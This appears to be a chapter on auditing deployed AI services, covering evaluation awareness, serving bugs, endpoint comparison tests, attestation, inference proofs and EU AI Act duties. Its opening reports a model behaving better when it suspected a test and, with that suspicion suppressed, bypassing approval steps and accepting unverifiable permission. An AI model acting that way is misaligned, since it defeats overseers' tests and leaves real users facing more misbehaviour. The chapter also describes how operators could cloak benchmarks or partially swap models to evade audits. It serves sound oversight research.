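- A natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into short descriptions in words, showed how often these mentioned a test.
- A follow-up question asked the model how likely it was that the conversation had been artificial.

All three measures gave high readings on Anthropic's behavioural tests, and higher ones for more suspicious scenarios, such as a request to buy nuclear material. But they agreed only weakly on which conversations the model had recognised as tests. They may capture different kinds of suspicion, or some of them may be unreliable. Scenarios built from employees' real Claude Code sessions aroused the least suspicion. The probes barely distinguished these from real use, although the other two measures did.

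*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs that the model suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. Anthropic saw no dramatic increase in evaluation awareness from earlier models to Mythos 5.

To find out whether Mythos 5's suspicion of being tested affected its behaviour, Anthropic used steering vectors to suppress the suspicion in 200 scenarios, chosen partly because the model often mentioned tests in them. One vector represented an AI behaving differently when observed. Suppressing it made the model mention tests less and misbehave more, mainly by accepting permission it could not verify and by bypassing approval steps. The model often went ahead even though its reasoning still noted the problem. Suppressing a second vector, for being monitored, increased misbehaviour without clearly reducing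 mentions of tests. Suppressing a third, for being in a test instead of a conversation, had no clear effect.

Anthropic also suppressed five irrelevant vectors, such as one for the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. These affected misbehaviour about as much as the first vector did, or less, so some of the increase may come from disturbing the model in any way. The experiment is moderate evidence that Mythos 5 behaves somewhat better when it suspects a test. Outsiders could not have run the experiment through a chatbot, because it requires access to the model's activations.

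Invented numbers show how much this could distort an audit. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.5% of sessions when it suspects a test and in 5% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 80% of an auditor's scenarios but only 10% of real sessions, the two rates are

in the audit: 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%

in real use: 0.1 × 0.5% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.55%

The auditor has the right weights and has counted correctly, but real users meet misbehaviour more than three times as often.

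Training can also make a model more aware of being graded. In another version of the model, Anthropic found signs of this awareness on coding tasks, though the model almost never mentioned it. The signs became more common during training in the tasks that were easiest to exploit. When Anthropic suppressed them, the model less often pointed out its own good conduct or announced that it was following instructions, but the content of its solutions seemed largely unchanged. The signs were rare in real sessions inside the company.

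Anthropic remained fairly confident that it could detect major problems in Mythos 5, partly because earlier models had behaved in use much as its tests predicted. But in its later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low", because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

The most useful remedy so far has been to build tests from real sessions, which Anthropic can do because it has the records. An auditor with only the weights would have to invent scenarios, which Mythos 5 recognised more readily.

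## Checking from outside what a model service is running

An auditor who has studied a model's weights still does not know whether a service runs them, or runs them correctly, and the operator may not know either.

### Faults behind an unchanged name

In August 2025, some Claude users began to get worse answers from models whose names had not changed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the software that runs the models.

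From 5 August, the first bug, a routing error, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming million-token context window. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The error was much rarer for customers who reached the model through other companies, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

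Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so an outside tester's chance of reaching a wrong server depends mainly on how many conversations they start. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, 100 requests in separate conversations have a 55% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once (1 − 0.992^100). If all 100 are in one conversation, the chance stays close to 0.8%.

On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers using Google's TPU chips began giving high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

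At about the same time, a bug in the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, began to affect the choice of the next token. To save time, the service used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and the bug sometimes made it drop the top one. Suppose a model is about to state the shop's return period and gives "30", the correct answer, a probability of 80%, "29" 15% and "28" 5%. If the software drops "30", the other two rescale to 75% and 25%, and the answer is always wrong instead of right 80% of the time. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. An auditor running a separate copy of the weights would have seen nothing wrong.

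Anthropic announced that it had found the causes on 12 September, according to its status page log, *Model output quality* (2025). That was more than five weeks after the routing bug began. Its benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a developer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", small automatic checks that programmers write for each piece of code. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service and said it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day. Users could not check that claim from their complaints alone, since a bug can make answers as poor as a deliberate reduction in quality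 would.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, ChatGPT had a new router that assigned each prompt to one of four variants of the model (regular, mini, nano or pro) and could switch on a "thinking" mode, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* explains. Part of the router, the "autoswitcher", broke for much of the day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 8 August that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Willison (2025) reproduces more of the statement, in which Altman also promised to adjust how the router decides and to make it clearer which model was answering. Anyone who tested "GPT-5" in ChatGPT on launch day and again a week later was therefore testing two different mixtures of models. Fable's users see a notice when a request goes to Opus, which addresses the same difficulty.

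Complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 had causes of another kind. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes, all of them in the program around the model:

| Change in Claude Code | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how much the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
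| The word limit that readers of the leaked source code had found in the staff version of the prompt | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic released the word limit to customers after several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss. It found the loss only when it removed prompt lines one at a time and used a wider set of evaluations. Two unrelated experiments, one running only inside the company, made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version that the public gets.

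The API was unaffected, so a tester who sent questions straight to the model would have found nothing. A recording of Claude Code's requests should have revealed all three changes, because the program sends the reasoning setting, the instruction to clear old reasoning and the system prompt with each request. But the recording would not have shown that the word limit did harm. If the limit lowered an agent's success rate from 80% to 77%, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts with each version to have a good chance of noticing.

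### Comparing two sets of answers

Scores throw away most of what an answer contains, since a long program counts only as a pass or a fail. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself, which needs far fewer answers. Their test has four steps:

1. Choose some prompts and collect several answers to each from a reference, such as published weights running on the tester's own machine.
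2. Collect the same number of answers from the endpoint, with the same temperature and maximum length.
3. Compute a distance between the two sets.
4. Work out how often a distance that large would arise by chance.

The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance is then

distance = (average similarity within the reference's answers) + (average similarity within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

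If both sets come from the same model with the same settings, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, so the distance differs from zero only by chance. The average covers only pairs of answers to the same prompt.

For example, take a single prompt, "The kettle is", and four two-word answers from each source:

| Reference | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| hot now | cold again |
| hot now | cold again |
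| hot again | cold now |
| cold now | hot again |

Within each set, the six pairs of answers agree at one position on average. The 16 pairs with one answer from each set agree at 0.75 positions on average. The distance is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.75 = 0.5.

To judge whether 0.5 is large, we can pool all eight answers and split them into two groups of four in every possible way. Of the 70 possible splits, 20 give a distance of at least 0.5. A result like this would occur 29% of the time even if the endpoint were faithful, so it is no evidence of a difference. With 40 answers from each source in the same proportions, the distance would be about 0.96, and fewer than one split in a million would give a distance that large.

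Gao and colleagues first tried the test on differences they had created. They used 25 unfinished Wikipedia passages in five languages, with ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long, and set the false-alarm rate at 5%. The altered models were either quantised or watermarked, meaning they had a slight bias in word choice that lets a company recognise its own output. In the median case, the test detected the difference 77.4% of the time. It did much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, a difference most users would not care about.

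The test also detected light fine-tuning, a single pass through 1,000 examples, more than half the time. It worked even when the examples were code and the test passages came from Wikipedia, which suggests that testers don't need to guess what an operator has retrained a model to do. Replacement by another model was the easiest change to detect. The test caught every swap except those between Llama models, where it caught about three in four.

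In summer 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints offering four of Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with the published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and repeated each test on ten samples. The test flagged 11 endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's. Each test cost a dollar or less.

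Some of the gaps were large. On the Wikipedia passages, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The sample answers suggest that Perplexity's version varied its wording less. A sampling setting, a cache of earlier answers or different weights could explain this, and the test cannot distinguish between them. A distance also does not show that answers are worse, since it was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on programming tasks.

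Together AI passed every test, although it was one of only two providers that disclosed changes of this kind. It disclosed quantisation, so either it did not quantise the tested models or the effect was too small to detect. Liang co-founded Together AI, which the researchers disclose, and they state that they showed the company no results before publication. Endpoints change, so these results describe only the endpoints as they were when tested, but the method works on any endpoint for which there is a reference.

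### When there is no copy of the weights

A tester can't run a closed model's weights to produce reference answers. The tester can instead compare the endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones, which can reveal a change but not whether the original was what the company had promised. To check an intermediary, the tester can compare its answers with those from the developer's own API.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) uses the second kind of reference to check "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It applies Gao and colleagues' test to eight model configurations from three such services. The models that one service sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed detectably from those of OpenAI's own models. A second method, which identifies models by comparing their answers with those of known models, supported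 this result. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the questions in the sample.

An operator can try to pass a test dishonestly in several ways, some of which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses. The operator can use a quantised copy of the right model, or recognise popular benchmark questions and send only those to the right model, much as a cloaking website shows Google's crawler a different page from the one visitors see. Testers can make their questions harder to recognise by writing their own prompts, which is possible with Gao and colleagues' test because it works without an answer key.

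The operator can also substitute a cheaper model on a random share of requests. This is surprisingly effective. Gao and colleagues' distance is the square of a difference between averages. If the operator substitutes a share s of the answers, the endpoint's average moves only s of the way towards the cheaper model's, so

distance = s² × (distance under full substitution)

Replacing 10% of answers produces 1% of the distance that full substitution would. Chance variation in the estimate shrinks in proportion to the number of answers, so the tester needs about 100 times as many. If 250 answers were just enough to detect full substitution, the tester would need roughly 25,000 to detect a 10% share. At 2024 prices, that would still have cost less than $100, but an operator might notice the traffic.

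*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds reference fingerprints for 16 models from ten families, then uses them to identify the model behind an intermediary and estimate what share of requests the intermediary diverts. An alarm counts as false only if the intermediary serves the claimed model in the reference configuration. This rule is sensible for a buyer who wants the official product, but it means that an alarm doesn't prove the intermediary is using a cheaper model, because the right model with an extra system prompt could also set it off.

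### Recognising a hidden prompt or document store

A distance from a reference shows that something is different, but an auditor usually wants to know what the difference is. In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) tried to recognise particular changes from the answers alone.

One experiment used 100 versions of a chatbot, each with its own four-sentence system prompt. In half of the prompts, one sentence told the model to prefer "time-tested, natural approaches" when giving advice. In the other half, the sentence in that position told it to judge each option on its merits. The questions were ordinary requests for advice, such as what to consider when choosing a multivitamin, and none contained words like "natural" or "traditional".

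In another experiment, 120 chatbots answered questions about an invented company. Half could retrieve only its public documents. The others could also retrieve internal papers on finance, staff or both.

The researchers turned each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far apart each pair of chatbots was across all the questions. They gave a standard classifier about 70% of the chatbots with their correct labels and had it sort the rest. They did the same with 100 fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model, half of which had seen questions and answers about politics in training. Guessing would be wrong half the time. The classifier's error rates were:

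| Questions asked | Biased sentence in the prompt | Restricted documents | Politics in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 17% | 30% |
| 5 | 33% | 5% | 22% |
| 10 | 25% | 1% | 20% |
| 25 | 13% | 0% | 14% |
| 100 | 4% | 0% | 12% |

The restricted documents were easy to detect because they contained facts that a chatbot without them could not know. The biased sentence only shifted the advice, so the classifier needed many more questions. Detection of the biased sentence also depended on the choice of classifier. With 100 questions, a different standard method made no errors and another had a 15% error rate.

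Helm and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the method fails completely. If a share ρ of the available questions reveals nothing about the difference, the chance that m questions picked at random all reveal nothing is ρ^m. They estimated ρ at about 0.41 for the biased sentence, so five random questions would all be useless only about 1% of the time. The classifier can still make mistakes when some of the questions are useful, and it was wrong a third of the time even with five questions chosen to bring out the bias.

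These questions were a favourable case because the researchers knew what they were looking for and wrote the questions to find it. They could also use the labelled chatbots to estimate which questions were informative, which worked better than choosing questions at random. Either way, the auditor needs dozens of labelled examples. To check for a company's secret prompt, the auditor would have to guess what it might contain and build chatbots with and without that content, preferably on the same model. A classifier trained to find a preference for natural remedies would be little use for detecting an instruction to favour the company's own products.

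The contrast between the prompts was also sharper than it might be in practice. The neutral prompts told the model to be even-handed, whereas many real prompts would not mention the matter. The researchers generated the other three sentences separately for each half, so the classifier may also have picked up accidental differences. That might help explain why it did better than chance even with questions like "What is the square root of 144?"

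### Checking the code that a browser receives

All these methods infer the cause from the answers. Identifying the program itself is more direct, and it is easiest when the program runs on the user's machine.

WhatsApp's web version encrypts and decrypts messages with a script that runs in the user's browser. If WhatsApp, or somebody who had broken into its servers, sent one person a script that leaked messages, that person would have no easy way to notice. In 2022 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, released Code Verify, a browser extension that checks the script using a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash. WhatsApp gives the hash of each new version to Cloudflare, an outside company. The extension computes the hash of the code the browser received and compares it with Cloudflare's copy. It shows a green symbol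 if they match and a red one if they do not.

A match means the user received the same code as everyone else, so researchers who study the public version are studying the code that user received. The extension does not check whether the code is safe, and it does not cover programs on WhatsApp's servers or the data the script fetches later.

Anyone who downloads a model can check its weights the same way, by computing the file's hash and comparing it with a published one. This doesn't work when the program runs on someone else's computer. Ana can ask the shop's server for the hash of its program, but a dishonest server can send back the hash she expects.

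### Attestation

Attestation deals with this by having a chip in the server vouch for the program. Suppose the shop ran its chatbot on such a machine. Before Ana's device sent her question, it would go through these steps:

1. **Measure.** As the machine starts, trusted hardware computes a hash of the first piece of software before running it. Each piece then does the same for the next. The resulting hashes are the measurement.
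2. **Sign.** Ana's device sends a random number. The chip signs a statement that contains this number, the measurement and an encryption key belonging to the measured program. It signs with a secret key that is supposed never to leave the chip. The random number prevents the server from reusing an old statement.
3. **Compare.** Ana's device checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, then looks for the measurement in a public record of approved versions.
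4. **Send.** If the measurement is there, the device encrypts the question so that only the measured program can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Somebody also has to connect the measurement to code that people can read. The usual way is to publish the source code and have outsiders build the program from it and check whether it gives the same hash.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, works this way. It handles requests too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone or a Mac. Apple records the measurement of every software release in a public append-only log, so it cannot remove an entry unnoticed. A user's device will not send data to a server whose measurement is not in the log. Apple also promised to publish the software for inspection and released tools for running it on a Mac. Its main aim was to keep requests private, even from its own staff, but an auditor can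 use the same evidence to identify which release handled a request.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to safety tests. A developer may not want to hand over its weights, and an auditor may not want to reveal the test questions, because the developer could train on them. The weights and questions therefore go into a protected area of a machine that neither side can look into. A program there runs the test, and the hardware signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the weights and the test. Users can later ask the service for an attestation that it is running the tested model. The researchers built a working prototype with Meta's Llama 3.1.

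This would have settled some of the questions in earlier cases. The weights of the full-precision model that Perplexity tested and those of the 8-bit copy it served would have had different hashes. If xAI had included Grok's system prompt in the measured software, the return of old instructions in July 2025 would have changed the measurement. An observer would have known within minutes that something had changed, but not that the change would lead Grok to praise Hitler.

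A measurement covers only what the designers include in it. Codex fetches its instructions from a remote address, and if a server program did the same, its measurement would stay the same even if the instructions changed. Retrieved text is harder to cover because nobody can list it in advance. When Grok 4 retrieved the name "MechaHitler" from the web and gave it as its surname, every part of the program could have matched a public record. To cover such cases, the measured program would have to keep a signed log of the text it fetched, and somebody would have to read the log.

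Attestation also misses any mistake in the approved software. Software with Anthropic's compiler bug would have had a valid measurement, but comparing answers might have caught the bug. The two checks therefore work best together. If an endpoint's answers change but its attestation does not, the auditor can rule out new software and look at the fetched text, the settings outside the measurement or the hardware.

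The guarantee depends on the chip's security. The operator being checked usually has the machine in its own building, and physical access makes attacks much easier. In an attack called TEE.fail, published in October 2025, university researchers attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can sign false attestations. A large AI company might hesitate to try this on thousands of machines in front of its staff, but a small reseller could do it in secret.

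### Proofs of inference

Cryptography can in principle remove the need to trust a chip. The operator publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. It then supplies a proof with each answer that the answer came from running those weights on a given context. Anyone can check the proof, and it is practically impossible to make a false one.

Producing a proof takes a lot of computation, because the operator has to turn every multiplication in the model into a statement it can prove. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by MobileNet, a small image classifier. Later systems are much faster. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proofs in under 15 minutes for language models with 13 billion parameters. *zkGPT* (2025) reports proofs in under 25 seconds, but for GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019. A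 chatbot answers in seconds, so at these speeds an operator could prove only a few answers that an auditor picked at random. If the auditor picked after the operator had sent its answers, the operator could not know in advance which ones to compute honestly.

A proof covers only the step from context to answer, not how the context was assembled or what happens to the answer afterwards. If the operator keeps the system prompt secret, the proof can show that the answer came from the committed weights and some hidden text, but not whether that text told the model to mislead the user. The proof also has to cover the random numbers used in sampling. Otherwise the operator could generate 50 answers, choose the one it liked best and truthfully prove that the model had produced it.

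## What the EU AI Act and recent audit proposals require to be examined

Attestation, proofs and access to logs need the operator's cooperation. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some of that cooperation. Companies must examine different things under the Act depending on whether they supply a model or a system, and on what the system is for.

### Who answers for the model and who for the system

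The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, predictions or decisions. (The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording.) A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many products. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. So a file of weights is a model, and Ana's shop chatbot, which adds a prompt, documents and a filter, is a system.

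The "provider" of a model or system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. A chatbot built on another company's model therefore has two providers, one for the model and one for the chatbot. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a "deployer".

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model, and to give companies that build on it the information they need. Providers of open-weight models are mostly exempt from these two duties. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate each model, including by attacking it, to reduce the risks they find, and to report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations.

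These duties concern models, but they cover more than the bare weights. Companies that sign the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice agree to test with tools and harnesses like those they expect people to use. This is sensible because a model's results can depend heavily on its harness. But the tests concern large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so they are unlikely to cover how another company's counselling app treats a distressed user.

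A company that builds on a model rarely takes over the duties for it. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, it becomes the provider of a modified model only if its own training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about six operations per parameter per token:

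6 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^18

That is less than a millionth of the threshold, yet a few training examples can greatly change a model's answers, as in the Taiwan experiment in *R1dacted*. The rule is easy to apply, but it measures the amount of training, not the change in behaviour. Writing a new system prompt involves no training, so it can never cross the threshold.

For systems, the purpose matters more. The Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or medical devices. Article 25 lists three ways another company can become the provider of such a system. It can put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, as datalawgy summarises in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

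Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives an example of a change of purpose. A company reaches a general-purpose chatbot through an API and uses a prompt template to make it rank job applicants. The company is now the provider of a high-risk system, though it has altered nothing in the chatbot. The answer is less clear if staff in a personnel department use the same chatbot to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves. (Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank that received support or comments for the series from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.)

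### What applies in December 2026

Many of these duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have begun to apply in August 2026:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025, with additions from 2 December 2026 |
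| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking generated text, sound and images | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk systems in listed fields, such as employment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

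One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management. The Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. It points companies to the Code of Practice, but following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act.

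The Omnibus kept the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. It also gave a larger role to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for models, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### A prompt changed overnight

Suppose a company called Harbour sells employers a chatbot for staff under stress. The chatbot runs on another company's model, and Harbour's system prompt instructs it to give a crisis line's number whenever someone mentions self-harm. An engineer then deletes that instruction while shortening the prompt. Claude Fable 5's self-harm results with and without the app's prompt showed that changes of this kind can matter a great deal.

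The model's developer has no new duty, because its model has not changed. As of December 2026, the AI Act does not require Harbour to retest the chatbot or to record or report the change. Harbour must still tell users that they are talking to an AI. If the engineer had added an instruction to deny being an AI, like the one Lin and colleagues found in a leaked prompt, Harbour would already be breaking the law. The Act's ban on manipulation that causes significant harm also applies, as do consumer and product-safety laws.

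Whether the chatbot counts as high-risk after August 2028 depends on how Harbour describes it. If Harbour sells it as a treatment for depression, it is probably a medical device that needs outside approval, which makes it high-risk. If Harbour offers only "wellbeing support", the chatbot may never be high-risk. A disclaimer might not be enough to keep it out of that category. According to datalawgy, under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a provider cannot exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its marketing.

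If the chatbot is high-risk, Harbour will have to keep logs and describe relevant changes in its technical documentation, so it should record the deletion. It has to repeat the full assessment only after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the provider assessed.

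Deleting the crisis line could well affect compliance. But if Harbour's initial assessment had said that the safety wording would be revised from time to time, Harbour could argue that it had planned the change. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write the initial assessment. A careful provider would list the permitted changes and the tests each one needs, but a vague plan could let a provider avoid retesting unless the authorities reject it.

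Harbour may also stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified this exemption. If a new prompt does not count as a significant design change, Harbour could launch in 2027 and have its instructions rewritten for years without coming under the rules.

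The duty to report, by contrast, depends on harm. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report "serious incidents", which include a death or serious harm to a person's health that a system causes directly or indirectly. For medical devices, most reports of harm go through medical-device law instead. Either way, the deletion itself is not an incident, so the authorities might never hear of it unless somebody came to harm and an investigator connected the harm with the missing line.

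An employer could also change the prompt, if Harbour allows it. Suppose an employer adds an instruction to tell managers which workers are struggling. The chatbot would then monitor staff, which is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the employer would become the provider, with a provider's duties. If the same employer deleted the crisis line from a chatbot that is not high-risk, it would take on no new duties.

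### Changes that pass from one component to the next

The definition of a substantial modification also applies to one system at a time. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The maker of the scoring program improves its accuracy, following a plan it declared in advance. Neither program counts as substantially modified, but the alarm program now receives scores unlike those its maker tested it on, and may miss patients who are getting worse.

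The Commission's draft guidelines deal with part of this. They cover systems in which several components jointly influence a decision, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to another firm, Arthur Cox. But those passages are about whether a system is high-risk, not who has to test the alarm program after the scoring program changes.

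Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), want audits to follow cascading effects through every component. In their example, a worker writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental-health chatbot. The service retrieves the worker's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside classifier decides that this is a crisis. An open-weight model then writes a reply based on a crisis plan, and the worker has a formal report on file for what may have been a passing remark.

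An earlier paper, *Caught in the Cascade* (Neumann and Singh, 2025), explains what the usual audits would miss in a similar chatbot. Auditing the model would show that it can recognise distress, and auditing the finished product would show how it responds to the worker. Neither would show how the stored messages and the classifier together turned a remark into a case. Neumann and Singh add that the escalation might be right, but that somebody should know how it happened.

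This is the same difficulty as in the refusal example, where a black-box test could not separate the prompt's effect from the filter's. It is worse when a different company runs each component, because each company sees only its own part. Neumann and Singh offer research directions, not a tested procedure. If an auditor switched components on and off in every combination, each added component would double the number of combinations to test. Four components give 16 combinations, and ten give 1,024. At 200 conversations per combination, the auditor would need 3,200 conversations for four components and more than 200,000 for ten. In practice the auditor would have to pick the combinations that seem most likely to cause trouble.

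### When to audit again

An auditor also has to decide when an old result no longer holds. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, written by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues for the safety organisation Apollo Research in 2023, proposes an audit before any change to a system's "affordances", the resources and opportunities it has for acting on the world, such as internet access. Its example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but could find a calculator online. Giving that model a browser changes what it can achieve without changing its weights.

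Some recent audit proposals treat system prompts and retrieval databases as parts of the system. A model with no hacking skills might acquire some if its prompt contained the manual for a hacking tool. A new prompt could therefore justify a new audit, and a changed database should always lead to one. Auditors can check a fixed database once, but they have to keep checking one that grows while people use it. A chatbot that searches the web needs continuous checking.

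By this standard, Harbour would need an audit before it let its chatbot email managers, and possibly another after the crisis line disappeared. The framework focuses on catastrophic risks and puts safety ahead of cost, so it is demanding for a wellbeing app. Even a large AI company would struggle to keep doing a full audit for every new prompt.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) aims to make repeated audits practical for companies with the most capable models. It warns of "configuration drift", in which an audit goes out of date because the company changes a prompt, a filter's threshold, the routing or a source of retrieved text while the model stays the same. It proposes a certificate naming the model version, the safety configuration and the way users reach the model. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade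 until somebody reviewed it. Automated tests would monitor the parts that change daily, a new release or an incident would trigger a review, and auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year.

It is hard to decide which changes are material, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on this yet. Counting every prompt edit would suspend certificates constantly, but a rule that ignored small edits would miss Harbour's deleted line. It seems a reasonable compromise to run a fixed set of tests after each edit and suspend the certificate only if the results change. This would work for Harbour if the tests included conversations about self-harm.

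### How much access auditors would get

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, each with more access than the one before:

| Level | Main kinds of access | Duration | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | API access to several versions of the model, with safety classifiers on or off; the model's reasoning and output probabilities; some internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
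| 2, moderate | Partial access to the model's internals; power to remove any safeguard; samples of training and test logs; records of past incidents; interviews across the company | Months | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; any process or decision | Years | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; hardware attestation; unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

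Even at the lowest level, auditors can switch a classifier off and see what it was blocking, which neither the weights nor an ordinary account would show them. They get white-box access to every model only at level 3. This order suits a company that wants to know whether its service is safe as it stands, because that often depends on the surrounding software. It is less suitable for finding a hidden trigger, where auditors may need the weights from the start.

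At level 1, auditors largely rely on the company's own account of what it runs. At level 2, they use statistical signatures to check that the model they tested is the one in service, much as Gao and colleagues compared endpoints with published weights. Level 4 is meant to detect a company that is trying to deceive its auditors.

In January 2026, the researchers considered only level 1 achievable immediately. They recommended it for all companies with leading models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible in 2027 if investment began soon. Several of the researchers work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and so might benefit if companies adopted the proposal. The proposal would not cover Harbour, which has no leading model of its own.

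### Checking a chatbot's account of itself against its records

Run-time records can show faults that neither weights nor conversations reveal. *Where the Evidence Lives* gives an example from Lita, an AI companion that the researchers built using an open-weight Qwen model. Nine colleagues chatted with Lita on Slack for about a month. Its software stored facts about each user, observations about their habits, and notes on how Lita was developing. When a new observation or note resembled an old one, the software was supposed to merge the two and increase the confidence assigned to the result.

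Afterwards the researchers took a list of claims about Lita, including some drawn from its notes about itself. They asked the nine users about the claims and decided which records would settle each one:

| Claim | Users' view | Records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lita remembers past conversations | 67% of the rating scale | The software kept all 253 facts and retrieved 39 of them more than once | Supported |
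| Lita is sensitive to sound | 72% | Words about sound appeared in 18.2% of the messages Lita sent unprompted, against 3.5% of users' messages | Supported |
| Lita understands users' interests | 50% | The software merged none of 402 observations and discarded 296 | The planned learning did not happen; some understanding is possible |
| Lita changes through its conversations | 1 of 9 agreed | The software merged none of 184 notes | The planned learning did not happen; other change is possible |

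The cause was a small programming mistake in how the software compared entries. It split each entry into words at the spaces and looked for at least three words in common. The entries were in Japanese, which does not normally put spaces between words, so each entry counted as a single word and no two could match. An auditor who tried the same code on English text might have seen it work.

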